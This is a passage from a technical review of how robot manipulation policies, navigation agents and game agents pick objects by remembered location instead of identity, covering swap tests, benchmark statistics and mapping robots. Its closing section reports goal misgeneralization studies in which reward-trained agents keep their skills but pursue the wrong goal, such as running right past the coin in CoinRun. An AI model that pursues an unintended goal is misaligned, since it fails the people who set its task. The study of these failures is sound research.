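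The tester should also fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks convincing makes an ordinary confidence interval too narrow. Sequential tests are designed to allow early stopping, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that they needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods. As *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out, a test that stops early needs a confidence sequence, an interval that stays valid no matter when the tester stops.

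### Records that the published scores cannot prove

Most papers publish only an average, which often isn't enough to tell whether a gain is real. Suppose an older policy completes 485 of 500 episodes and a newer one completes 490. The strength of the evidence for a gain depends on which episodes each policy failed, and these scores don't show that. If the newer policy succeeded wherever the older one did and in five more episodes, the one-sided McNemar p-value is 0.03. If the two policies failed in different episodes, the newer one gained 15 and lost 10, and the p-value is 0.21.

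Jiang and colleagues worked out which claimed records would be significant however the episodes matched up. On LIBERO, only 19.8% of them were.

| Benchmark | Claimed records that are provably significant |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

The other claims may be true, and many would probably be settled if the papers had included the outcome of every episode. RoboCasa and RoboTwin do better partly because they have fewer published results and the gaps between those results are larger. The same problem affects claims that a repair improved a policy's results after a swap.

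### The objection that the new layout is harder

A drop in success after a swap may only mean that the new layout is harder or unfamiliar. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) concludes that its policy failed after swaps because the new layouts, which required the arm to approach from a different direction, were too far from the training data for the policy to recover. This explanation is hard to rule out if success is the only score.

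Recording where the arm goes helps most in telling reliance on location from general difficulty. General difficulty should produce missed grasps and scattered movements, but five of Zhang and colleagues' six models closed the gripper at the training location almost every time. Emukpere and colleagues also score whether the arm grasps any object, which helps because an arm that still grasps well in the new layout hasn't lost that skill.

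A controller that receives the true position, like Bhatia and colleagues', can show that the layout is physically possible, but it doesn't rule out visual unfamiliarity because it doesn't use the camera.

A tester can address unfamiliarity by testing only what the training data contain and counting the examples to check. Jiang and colleagues did this with a request to stack a green block on a yellow one. They counted 41 demonstrations of that order and 30 of the reverse, so the reversed request was not much less familiar. One policy's success rate still fell from 20.8% to 9.7% when the request was reversed, and the 95% interval for the drop was 5 to 17 points. Another's fell from 59.7% to 53.1%, but the interval for that drop included zero.

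It also helps if the same policy can handle the layout under other conditions. Zhang and colleagues changed how π0.5 combines its inputs, without retraining it. The policy then reached for the moved orange juice in all 50 trials, up from 14 of 50, so the layout was clearly within its abilities.

The objection is partly right, because a policy might look for the sugar when the shelf is familiar and go to slot three only when the shelf looks strange. But it would still rely on location whenever someone rearranges the jars, which is when the choice of cue matters.

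### Failures that an average hides

The position of an object irrelevant to the task can also matter. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* (posted August 2026), An, He and colleagues moved one such object around the table and kept everything else fixed. They tested five policies, including π0 and π0.5. Average failure rates ranged from 15% to 58% depending on the policy and benchmark, but the failures clustered in particular regions, which they call *positional blind spots* and which differed between policies.

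Suppose the flour can be in any of 49 places, and the robot always fails in three of them and fails 2% of the time in the rest. The average failure rate is 8%, but someone who sees only that average can't tell that most of the failures come from three places. A tester who always puts the flour in the same place will probably miss all three.

To find such regions, An and colleagues divided the table into a 7-by-7 grid and ran 20 trials in each cell, 980 in all. They flagged the seven cells whose failure rates stood out most from the rest, and checked the result against a finer map that took about ten times as many trials.

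| How they spent the 980 trials | Share of the blind spots found | Share of flagged area that was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, 20 per cell | 82% | 64% |
| Five per cell, then the rest on the ten worst | 60% | 46% |
| At random over the table | 49% | 37% |

Five trials per cell are probably too few to decide where to look next. The even spread also produced false alarms, partly because the method always flags seven cells, no matter how small the blind spots are.

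These failures are evidence of sensitivity to position, but not of choosing by location, because the study counted unfinished tasks and didn't record which object the arm took. They do complicate a swap test, since the robot may fail because of where the salt stands after it changes places with the sugar. The control that rearranges the other jars while the sugar stays put can reveal this if it covers several positions.

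### Whether present tests can verify what VLAs do

A position paper from June 2026 makes a broader challenge. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that present evaluations cannot verify that VLAs reason about the physical world. They separate understanding what to do from deciding how to move, given properties such as weight and friction. A success rate combines the two, and they identify three things that it leaves unknown:

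- **The cause of a result.** A robot may fail because it misunderstood the request or because it couldn't carry it out.
- **The source of an ability.** It may come from pretraining on images and text, from robot data, or from both. An object that is new to the robot data may be familiar from pretraining.
- **What robot training has erased.** The pretrained model may have been able to recognise an impossible request, but benchmarks that contain only possible ones can't show whether that ability survives.

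They add that scoring a task in stages shows where it failed but not why. They propose holding either the meaning or the physical conditions fixed while varying the other. For example, a tester could ask for "the heavier cup" when the two cups look alike, and score the choice separately from the lift.

The argument is sound for success rates alone, but it doesn't describe all current tests. A year earlier, *From Intention to Execution* (2025) had scored intention separately from success. Most of the VLAs it tested showed the right intention 80% to 100% of the time but completed far fewer tasks. *LangGap* (March 2026) kept LIBERO's scenes and changed the requests. π0.5's success rate fell from 93.8% to 21.4%, and it failed all 260 episodes in which only the destination changed.

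*STAGE* (2026) keeps the image fixed, changes the meaning of the request, and measures whether the action changes. It also includes invalid requests, and OpenVLA acted on 92.7% of them. *Mind2Act World* (2026) gives separate scores for understanding, physical action, and the two combined.

The claim about stages is also too strong once a tester adds a swap. If the sugar is in slot one and the gripper repeatedly closes on the salt in slot three, the error isn't just a failed grasp of the sugar. A swap test can therefore verify a narrow claim about which cue decides the choice. The second and third points still largely hold, because the test can't show where an ability came from or whether a policy that went to the wrong place could have found the object.

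### What a report should contain

- What the request meant, and the definitions of reach and success.
- The object pairs, places and start states, with the number of trials for each.
- Where the gripper first closed, as counts for each pair.
- The outcome of every episode, matched by start state, with the numbers gained and lost.
- Intervals, the method behind them, what counted as an independent unit, and the rule for stopping.
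- Results for the original layout and for a controller given the true positions, and whether each placement occurs in the training data.
- The exact instruction text that reached the policy, the model version, the random seeds, and the hardware and software.

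## What these tests have found in robot arms

Several groups have run swap and request-change tests on robot arms, mostly in LIBERO. Nearly all the VLAs they tested usually took the wrong object. π0.5 took the right object more often than any other model, but the studies differ on which wrong object it took when the request changed.

### Swapped objects

Zhou and colleagues gave the first broad demonstration in 2025 with LIBERO-PRO, where success rates dropped sharply when objects changed places. The instruction fault in LIBERO-PRO's released code doesn't affect that result. Later studies also recorded where the arm went.

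In the five-task swap by Zhang and colleagues, the five models that returned to the training place in 796 of 800 episodes never closed the gripper first on the requested object. π0.5 closed it at the training place in 121 of 200 episodes, on the requested object in 42 and somewhere else in 37. When the researchers then ran all ten Object tasks, using different saved versions of some models, the same five returned to the training place in 466 to 496 of 500 episodes each.

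Chen and colleagues measured success on all four suites, with 500 episodes for each figure. GR00T N1.7 is a newer version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.

| Suite | π0.5, original | π0.5, swapped | GR00T N1.7, original | GR00T N1.7, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 46.6% | 93.6% | 1.2% |
| Object | 98.6% | 18.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 34.2% | 94.2% | 2.2% |
| Long | 91.8% | 9.4% | 89.0% | 0.2% |

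Zhang and colleagues tested π0.5 separately on the first three suites and got 45.2%, 16.6% and 33.2%, all within two points of the figures above.

π0.5's better results on Spatial and Goal don't necessarily mean that it finds moved objects there. On Spatial, π0, π0-FAST (a version of π0 that generates its motions piece by piece, as a language model generates words) and π0.5 all reached the requested bowl in every episode of nine tasks and in no episode of the tenth. Yet π0 and π0-FAST never reached a swapped object in the Object suite. The likeliest explanation is that in those nine tasks the bowl was still where the arm expected it, and the swap had moved something else. Chen and colleagues note that LIBERO-PRO's swaps exchange either objects or destinations. If the plate moved, an arm could pick up the right bowl and carry it to the plate's old position, which would explain how π0 reached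 the bowl in 90% of episodes but completed only 8.4%. The Object suite is therefore the better place to look for evidence about choosing an object.

Pang and colleagues found that OpenVLA succeeded only at two familiar places. When they removed every other object and repeated the test, the pattern of successes hardly changed, so clutter was not the problem. OpenVLA also failed every trial at four new positions, including one centred only about 7 cm from a familiar place, according to their published coordinates. All these trials used the fresh reset that lowered OpenVLA's success rate even on the original layouts, so the measured rates may be too low.

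There is less evidence from physical robots. Chen and colleagues trained a policy for a UR5e, an industrial robot arm, on 400 demonstrations in a single layout. It succeeded in all 40 trials in that layout and in 19 of 20 with reworded instructions. It succeeded in only 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions and in 4 of 20 after a swap. These success rates don't show how many of the failures were wrong choices. But the drop after objects moved is as large as in simulation, and rewording the instructions had little effect.

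### Changed requests

To distinguish the scene shortcut from the instruction shortcut, Zhang and colleagues ran request-change tests in five Object scenes where the two shortcuts and the requested object each led to a different place.

| Model | Episodes | Usual target's place | New object's training place | New object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
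| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT is the later version of OpenVLA, and TurboVLA is a small model built for speed. Across all six models, the gripper first closed on the requested object in 2 of 1,000 episodes.

The first three models mostly follow the scene, and the π models mostly follow the instruction to an old location. Their training data may explain part of this difference. The versions of OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA in this test had learned only the Object suite, where the scene is enough to identify the task. The π models had also learned the Goal suite, where only the instruction identifies it. SmolVLA fits this explanation less well, because a single version serves all the suites and still mostly followed the scene.

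A model that relies on location can also succeed on a changed request. On LIBERO-PRO's ten changed Object tasks, π0 reached the requested object 10% of the time. All of these successes came from one task, a request for alphabet soup, which it reached in nearly every episode. The soup was probably where it had been in training, so π0 could reach it by going to the location it had learned. The Goal suite has the same weakness throughout, since its objects keep their places when only the request changes. π0.5's reach rate of 65.4% on changed Goal tasks is therefore poor evidence that it identifies the requested object.

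In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran request changes in simulation and on real arms. They are a different team from the Jiang and colleagues who built the probe without language. Besides π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, they tested two *world-action models*, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. They recorded which object the arm made a committed approach to or tried to handle.

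| Setting | Model | Went for the requested object | Went for the original target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real arm, six scenes | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real arm, six scenes | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Learning to predict the scene evidently didn't make the two world-action models follow the request. The fault also appeared in the real-arm tests, so LIBERO's graphics and saved start states are unlikely to explain it. Most of the wrong choices still ended in a completed task. The real arm running GR00T N1.7 finished the original task in 90.8% of the trials in which it hadn't been asked to.

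Results are more uneven on LIBERO-CF, the benchmark by Fang and colleagues that adds new requests to old layouts. Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 on it and found reach rates of 30.3% on its Spatial tasks, 7.4% on its Object tasks and 15.5% on tasks with objects absent from the LIBERO training data. The rates on Spatial tasks varied widely by object. In the five tasks that ask for the ramekin (a small baking dish), the arm reached it in about 1 of 250 episodes. In the five that ask for the cookie box, it reached the box in 116 of 250. Both names had appeared in the Spatial suite's training instructions only to describe where the bowl was.

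The five cookie-box tasks use the same instruction in different layouts. π0.5 reached the box in all 50 episodes in one layout and in 2 of 50 in another. Results should not vary that much for a policy that reliably found the box, or for one that looked up a single place for each instruction. The box may sometimes have been close to the bowl that the arm usually took from that scene, but these scores can't confirm that.

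### Two accounts of π0.5

The two studies of changed requests got different results for π0.5. Jiang and colleagues found that it stuck with the original target 86.5% of the time, which looks like the scene shortcut. Zhang and colleagues found that it went to the newly named object's training place in 157 of 200 episodes, and to the original target's place in 36, or 18%. Both studies used LIBERO-Object and worded the new request exactly as in training.

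On LIBERO-PRO's ten changed Object tasks, Zhang and colleagues measured a reach rate of 13.0%, the same figure that Jiang and colleagues report for the requested object. The two groups disagree about where the arm goes the rest of the time.

**The choice of replacement object** explains part of it. Zhang and colleagues picked one request per scene to keep the two shortcuts apart. Jiang and colleagues asked for each of the other five objects in all ten scenes, for 50 combinations. In 20 of them, the new object had the same training place as the original target, because the suite's requested objects share just two training places. Both shortcuts then lead to the original target, so those combinations can't distinguish them.

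Suppose π0.5 behaved in the other 30 combinations as it did for Zhang and colleagues. The share of trials that end at the original target would be about

$$0.4 \times 100\% + 0.6 \times 18\% \approx 51\%$$

That covers roughly half of the distance from 18% to 86.5%, and leaves about 35 points unexplained.

The rest is a real conflict between the two papers' results. In at least 20 of the other 30 combinations, neither the new object nor the original target can have been at the new object's training place, so an arm using the instruction shortcut would have reached for a third object or an empty spot there. At the rate Zhang and colleagues observed, this should have happened in about 31% of all trials, but the percentages from Jiang and colleagues allow for only about 0.5%.

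A failure to deliver the new instruction is an unlikely cause. If the policy had still been receiving the original sentence, as in LIBERO-PRO's faulty code, it should have completed the original task about 98% of the time, but it did so in 69.5% of trials. Zhang and colleagues' scores also suggest that their policy received the new instructions.

**The checkpoint**, the saved version of the model, is a better candidate. Zhang and colleagues tested the version of π0.5 that its developers released for LIBERO. Jiang and colleagues used public versions where they existed and otherwise trained their own, but they don't say which version of π0.5 they tested. Two versions can score the same on the original tasks and still rely on different shortcuts, because both shortcuts fit the Object demonstrations equally well.

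Differences in scoring may also contribute. One study scored the first time the gripper closed, while the other scored a committed approach or an attempt to handle an object, so an arm that changed course could be scored differently in the two studies. Running both sets of requests on one named checkpoint and recording where the gripper first closes would probably settle the matter. For now, it is safer to say that π0.5 usually fails to follow a changed request than to say which shortcut it uses.

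### What the wrong choice looks like

Of the 381 episodes of π0.5 that Chen and colleagues labelled, 69% showed familiar behaviour. The arm repeated the original task in 200 episodes, performed another task from training in 59 and mixed parts of familiar tasks in 5. In 101 episodes it did, or nearly did, what the change required. The other 16, or 4%, showed no coherent motion.

This table breaks the results down by type of change, which is more informative. It leaves out three small sets of trials and the reworded locations, where the old motion could still be right.

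| Suite and change | Trials | Original task | Another learned task | Did what was required | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object: two objects swapped | 30 | 25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Object: target moved 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Goal: new verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Goal: new object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal: new destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Goal: several changes at once | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
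| Spatial: new object | 30 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Spatial: new destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long: one of two objects replaced | 30 | 24 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Long: new destination | 30 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The arm that went to the old place after 25 of 30 swaps followed its target in 25 of 30 trials when the target moved only 10 cm. This suggests that the two tests differ in more than how far the target moves.

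New destinations caused some of the most consistent failures. On Spatial and Long, the arm kept to the old placement in 59 of 60 trials. π0.5 failed completely on LangGap's changed destinations, which fits this pattern. An arm can therefore pick up the right object and still put it in a memorized location.

GR00T N1.7 also fell back on familiar behaviour in most of the same 381 trials (73%). It did what was required in 14% and lost coherent motion in 13%, mostly on the Goal suite.

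In the nine trials that combined a swap with a 10 cm shift, π0.5 always went to the displaced wrong object. That object was not at the stored position, so the arm must have used the image to find it. This rules out both ignoring the image and pure replay as explanations for the error.

With only nine trials, the true rate could be as low as 72% at 95% confidence. But a blind agent, or one replaying motions, would produce even a few such results only by luck.

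π0.5 isn't deaf to the instruction either. When several parts of a Goal instruction changed at once, the arm switched to a different learned task in 21 of 30 trials. If it had ignored the words, it would have had no reason to switch, since the scene was the same. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy responds to both the words and the image but fails to combine them when choosing what to do. It picks a familiar behaviour, then uses the camera to carry it out neatly.

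That description may not fit every model. In tests by Pang and colleagues, OpenVLA's arm went to the familiar place and closed on empty space if the target wasn't there, which looks much more like following stored coordinates. An evaluator who sees an arm return to an old place should therefore run the shifted version before assuming that camera input affects the movement.

### Requests for things that aren't there

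Jiang and colleagues tested what a robot arm does when the instruction names something that isn't on the table. They replaced every object name in the instruction with a noun drawn at random from a list of 99, which included "volcano" and "trophy". In a separate test, they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence. In both tests, they counted how often the arm still completed the original task.

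| Suite and model | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, π0.5 | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| Object, GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 94.4% | 52.8% |
| Object, FastWAM | 100.0% | 92.6% | 87.0% |
| Object, LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 83.4% | 49.2% |
| Goal, π0.5 | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| Goal, GR00T N1.7 | 97.5% | 75.2% | 4.0% |
| Goal, FastWAM | 97.0% | 49.0% | 4.8% |
| Goal, LingBot-VA | 97.2% | 61.4% | 12.0% |

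In the Object suite, an arm told to put a volcano in a trophy will usually put the soup in the basket. The object names hardly matter because the scene identifies the task. In the Goal suite, a random sentence reduces success to about the rate expected from guessing among ten tasks. Replacing only the nouns with random ones lowers success less, probably because the verb and sentence structure still give some information about the task.

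Such requests have no right answer, so it is more informative to compare them with requests for a real object. π0.5 completed the original Object task in 96.6% of episodes when the instruction used random nouns, but in only 69.5% when it named another object in view. A familiar name therefore disturbs the usual behaviour more than a meaningless one, even in the study that found π0.5 mostly stuck to the original target.

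### When the arm does find the object

The main exception to all this is π0.5, and some of its successes are better evidence than others.

High scores on milder tests are the weakest evidence that a model identifies objects. LIBERO-Plus, another extended version of LIBERO, includes 1,525 tasks with changed layouts. Zhang and colleagues found that all six models, including those that almost never reached the requested object after a swap in the Object suite, reached it in 88% to 95% of these tasks. The changed layouts evidently seldom force a model to choose between the requested object and the place where it used to be.

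Short moves are only slightly better evidence. In their graded displacement test, Zhang and colleagues moved three Goal objects and left their old places empty. The table gives the reach rates of all six models.

| Distance moved | Episodes | OpenVLA-OFT | SmolVLA | TurboVLA | π0 | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 40 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 42.5% | 80.0% | 100.0% |
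| 20 to 30 cm | 40 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Over 30 cm | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 24.0% |

π0.5 reached all 40 of the objects that had moved less than 20 cm. It didn't quite manage that in the Object suite, where it reached the target in 179 of 200 episodes at such distances, 16 of 143 at 20 to 30 cm and none of 246 beyond that. And π0-FAST reached 80% of the nearby Goal objects although it never reached a swapped Object target in 500 episodes. Finding something close to the old place, with no rival standing there, doesn't require knowing what it is.

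Direction matters as well as distance. π0.5 reached a bowl that had moved 26.5 cm in all ten episodes, but reached one that had moved 22.5 cm in a different direction in only two. An evaluator who tests only one direction could badly misjudge how far from its usual target camera input can guide the arm.

The best evidence that π0.5 can sometimes find an object by its identity comes from tests that moved the object a long way or swapped it with another object. π0.5 reached a wine bottle 41.5 cm from its training position in 7 of 10 episodes, and that distance is too great for a small correction to a remembered movement. In the swap test, it reached the orange juice 25.6 cm from its usual position in 14 of 50 episodes, even though another object stood where the juice used to be. However, it never completed the task with the bottle at that distance, and it completed the task with the swapped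 juice in only 3 of 50 episodes.

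## Evidence from household, navigation and game agents

Table-top robot arms are the best-tested case, but other agents also rely on an object's location rather than its identity. The clearest evidence comes from video-game agents trained by reward, without demonstrations. Tests of robots that move around a home are less informative because they mostly count finished tasks and don't record which object the robot went for.

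### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

Putting a robot in a home it has never seen tests something different from swapping two jars. If the robot finds the sugar in a new kitchen, it isn't replaying fixed coordinates from training. But it may still rely on location, for example by reaching for whatever is beside the stove because the sugar was usually there in the training homes.

In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues replaced the written instruction with a point in space where the gripper should touch the object. They trained the policies on 23 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with a hand-held gripper in 424 environments. A mobile robot then tried to pick up 25 unfamiliar objects in five unfamiliar settings, including a kitchen and a storage cabinet. It succeeded in 83% of 250 first attempts when a person marked the object, and in 81% when a vision-language model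 marked it.

The person or the vision-language model had already chosen the object, so the policy only had to reach and grasp it. These results are good evidence that a policy can grasp objects in new places, but they don't show which cue it would use to choose one.

For comparison, the researchers gave ordinary instructions to a version of π0.5 on a fixed arm with ten unfamiliar objects. It succeeded in 25% of attempts, but that figure doesn't separate wrong choices from failed grasps. Their simulator separates them by recording a wrong pick only if the gripper touched another object and never touched the requested one. It has other categories for empty grasps, touches without a grasp and lifts that were too low.

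In those simulated trials, π0.5 picked more wrong objects as the number of other objects rose from none to four. The contact policy did too when a vision-language model chose the point. Its success stayed stable when it received the requested object's true position, so choosing the object was part of the difficulty. But the trials can't show whether a location cue caused the wrong picks, because the simulator scatters the objects anew each time and no object has a usual place.

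Simulated kitchens have a similar gap. Jiang and colleagues note in their benchmark audit that RoboCasa generates its scenes and objects procedurally. This avoids LIBERO's fixed layouts, but RoboCasa's usual score is a plain success rate, with no separate count of wrong choices.

A proper household swap test needs a home where the robot has already learned to fetch several items from their usual shelves. Cui and colleagues had a different aim and did not run such a test in their real rooms. The shelves should also be open, because a robot that can't see into a cupboard has good reason to try the usual one first.

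### When the robot's map is out of date

A robot that moves between rooms has to remember things it can't see, so many systems keep a map of objects and their positions. If someone moves the sugar while the robot is away, the robot may drive to the old position because its map still lists the sugar there. Someone watching only the robot's movements couldn't distinguish this from a location shortcut.

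One new look at the shelf can correct an outdated map, which is an accurate record of that particular shelf at an earlier time, but it doesn't remove a learned shortcut, which is in the policy's trained parameters. It is sensible for the robot to go first to the last known place, as it is for a person looking for their keys, but taking the salt on arrival is a mistake.

Suppose someone has swapped the sugar and the salt and then asks for sugar.

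| What the tester does before asking | Robot with a map that it updates | Robot with a location shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the robot away from the shelf | Goes to slot three, finds no sugar and searches | Takes the salt from slot three |
| Lets the robot scan the shelf again | Takes the sugar from slot one | Takes the salt from slot three |
| Erases the map | Searches for the sugar | Takes the salt from slot three |

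The second test is the most useful. The first can mislead, because a robot that relies on its map and doesn't check the label on arrival will also take the salt.

Maggio, Shaikewitz and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation*, built this kind of checking into a mobile robot with arms. An operator first drove the robot around so that it could map the room. An experimenter then moved half the objects by exchanging their places, and the robot had to put everything back. It worked in four stages:

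1. **Visit each remembered place.** The software works out where the object should appear in the current camera image.
2. **Look for the object by name.** An image model searches that image for, say, a paper towel roll. If it finds none, the software marks the object as missing.
3. **Search the newer images.** The software looks for the same names in pictures taken since the last search.
4. **Return the object.** The robot drives to the new location, finds the object again in the live image, grasps it and carries it to its original place.

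Here the old location is part of the request, and the robot uses the name to decide what to pick up. But if the camera can't find the object at the moment of grasping, the robot may fall back on the shape and position stored in its map.

Other studies have measured how outdated records affect performance. *HSGNav* (2026) compared two versions of a navigation robot, one that kept records its camera had disproved and one that discarded them. They did equally well after the first round of moves, but by the third, the first version succeeded in 60.8% of searches and the second in 78.4%. The second version sometimes discarded the record of an object that was still there, but new observations made the object findable again in 93.3% of these cases.

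In *Point-Level Refinable Semantic Mapping for Spatial Understanding* (2026), a robot carried out seven searches in a row after people had moved objects. It travelled 76.41 m with an updating map and 103.22 m without updates, because without them it kept revisiting old locations. *Physical AI* reports that in pick-and-drop tasks in changing rooms, DynaMem, which updates its map, had a 70% success rate, while OK-Robot, which doesn't, had 30%. These are different systems, so the map may not explain the whole gap. Even DynaMem keeps a moved object at its old position until the camera sees that the space is empty.

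A robot can also try to predict where an object has gone. *Beyond the Remembered World* (2026) illustrates this with a single example, in which a robot that relies on the last sighting of a cup first inspects an empty pantry rack, while one that predicts the cup's movements goes to the office and finds it. Such predictions rely on learned regularities about where things usually are, which is harmless as long as the robot checks what it finds.

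None of these failures is evidence of a learned shortcut, but they mean that a tester who runs a swap test on a mobile robot has to report whether the robot keeps a map and when it last saw the shelf.

### Navigation without looking or listening

Navigation researchers found in 2018 that agents could score well without information their tasks were supposed to require. In one task, an agent has to explore a simulated house to answer a question such as "What color is the car?" *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested a method that never enters the house. It finds the same question, or the most similar one, in the training set and gives that question's most frequent answer.

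This lookup was right 48.45% of the time. The best exploring agent scored 53.58% when it started 10 steps from the object, but only 44.32% when it started 50 steps away. The lookup did well because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, and many had one especially common answer. This doesn't show that the exploring agents used the same lookup.

In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) trained agents with some inputs replaced by zeros. Their main task was Room-to-Room, in which an agent follows written directions through images of real homes. Every agent still received its previous action and a list of available moves, so it could tell when a wall was in the way.

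They used two training methods. In *teacher forcing*, the agent always follows the correct route during training, whatever it would have chosen. In *student forcing*, it follows its own choices, and training compares each one with the step that leads most directly to the goal.

| What the agent receives | New homes, teacher forcing | New homes, student forcing | Training homes, student forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
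| Images and directions | 19.6% | 21.8% | 38.6% |
| Directions only | 22.1% | 13.9% | 15.4% |
| Images only | 16.6% | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

The paper's best-known result, shown in the first column, is that a blind agent beat the full agent in new homes. This advantage disappeared under student forcing, so it was due to how those agents learned as well as to the task.

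The last column is closer to the jar problem. An agent without directions reached the destination 30.6% of the time in homes from the training set and 13.3% of the time in new homes. The agent evidently learns a good deal about where people usually ask to go in the training homes, which makes a scene shortcut possible.

In a test in simulated kitchens, an agent had to approach the fridge, the garbage can or the microwave, depending on the question. Without the question, it succeeded 35.6% of the time in familiar kitchens, about as often as an agent choosing among the three at random. Such a score can easily be mistaken for evidence of dataset bias. The full agent succeeded 77.7% of the time, which shows that it used the question in those kitchens.

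Newer navigation models are much stronger. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) tested four that complete roughly 54% to 65% of routes on a later version of Room-to-Room. The researchers blurred parts of the images, deleted words or replaced them with their opposites, and measured how much the planned path changed. All four models responded to changes in the current images, the instruction and the images in memory.

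That makes it unlikely that the models completely ignore the instruction or the images, but they could still be using shortcuts. At 200 decision points, people marked the parts of the image that mattered for the next move. Of the 1% of pixels with the most influence on the path, between 48% and 66% lay inside those marked areas, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that the influence of the rest may come from accidental correlations in the training data. Nobody moved a landmark in this test, so it can't distinguish a model that finds the kitchen by sight from one that turns left because kitchens are usually on the left.

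The design of *VLN-NF* (2026) could help with part of this. It pairs each ordinary instruction with one whose target is missing, keeping the building, starting point and target room the same. The right answer is then to report that the target isn't there, whereas the removal tests on robot arms had no right answer to a request for a missing object.

### Game agents trained by reward

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trying actions rather than from a demonstrator. It receives a numerical reward for good outcomes and gradually does more of whatever led to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used this method to train an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward.

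Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin at random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

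A raw score can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a script that just runs and jumps to the right.

The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Armstrong and colleagues, who were presenting their own proprietary remedy, also trained an agent that got the coin in 71.70% of levels, which means that many of the coins the other agent missed were within reach.

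The coin had always stood beside a wall, so Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was running towards the wall by making the end wall passable. In all 114 episodes where it reached the wall, the agent ran straight through, so it had learned to go right rather than to go to the wall.

The training method also produces a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Two parts of the same system had therefore learned different rules from the same levels, neither based on the coin.

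### Why a correct reward does not prevent it

CoinRun correctly rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned as much reward as looking for the coin. The jar demonstrations have the same ambiguity.

A few counterexamples may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse a mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Let *α* be the share of training mazes in which going to the corner is the wrong policy, and scale the reward so that the best possible total is 1. A policy that always goes to the corner does as well as the best policy in the other mazes, and loses at most 1 in each of these, so

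$$V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{corner}} \le \alpha$$

where *V* is a policy's average reward over the training mazes. Real training stops somewhere short of perfection. If it accepts any policy within *ε* of the best, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, it can accept the one that always goes to the corner.

In the maze experiments, standard training kept producing agents that went to the corner until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Training that focused on the mazes where the agent's score fell furthest below the best possible score needed only 1% to prevent this.

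How much an object's position must vary during training differs between tasks. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the agent's reliance on location. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In a maze, however, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

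These results show that the fault isn't limited to imitation learning, and they weaken covariate shift as a general explanation. A reward-trained agent trains entirely in situations that its own actions produced, so it gets plenty of practice recovering from mistakes. It can still learn the wrong rule because its actions can't move the coin.

The games are simpler than the robot tests because the agent receives no instruction and usually has only one object to find, so it can't show an instruction shortcut or choose the wrong jar. Moving the coin is like moving the sugar and leaving slot three empty.

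### A maze agent that uses both cues

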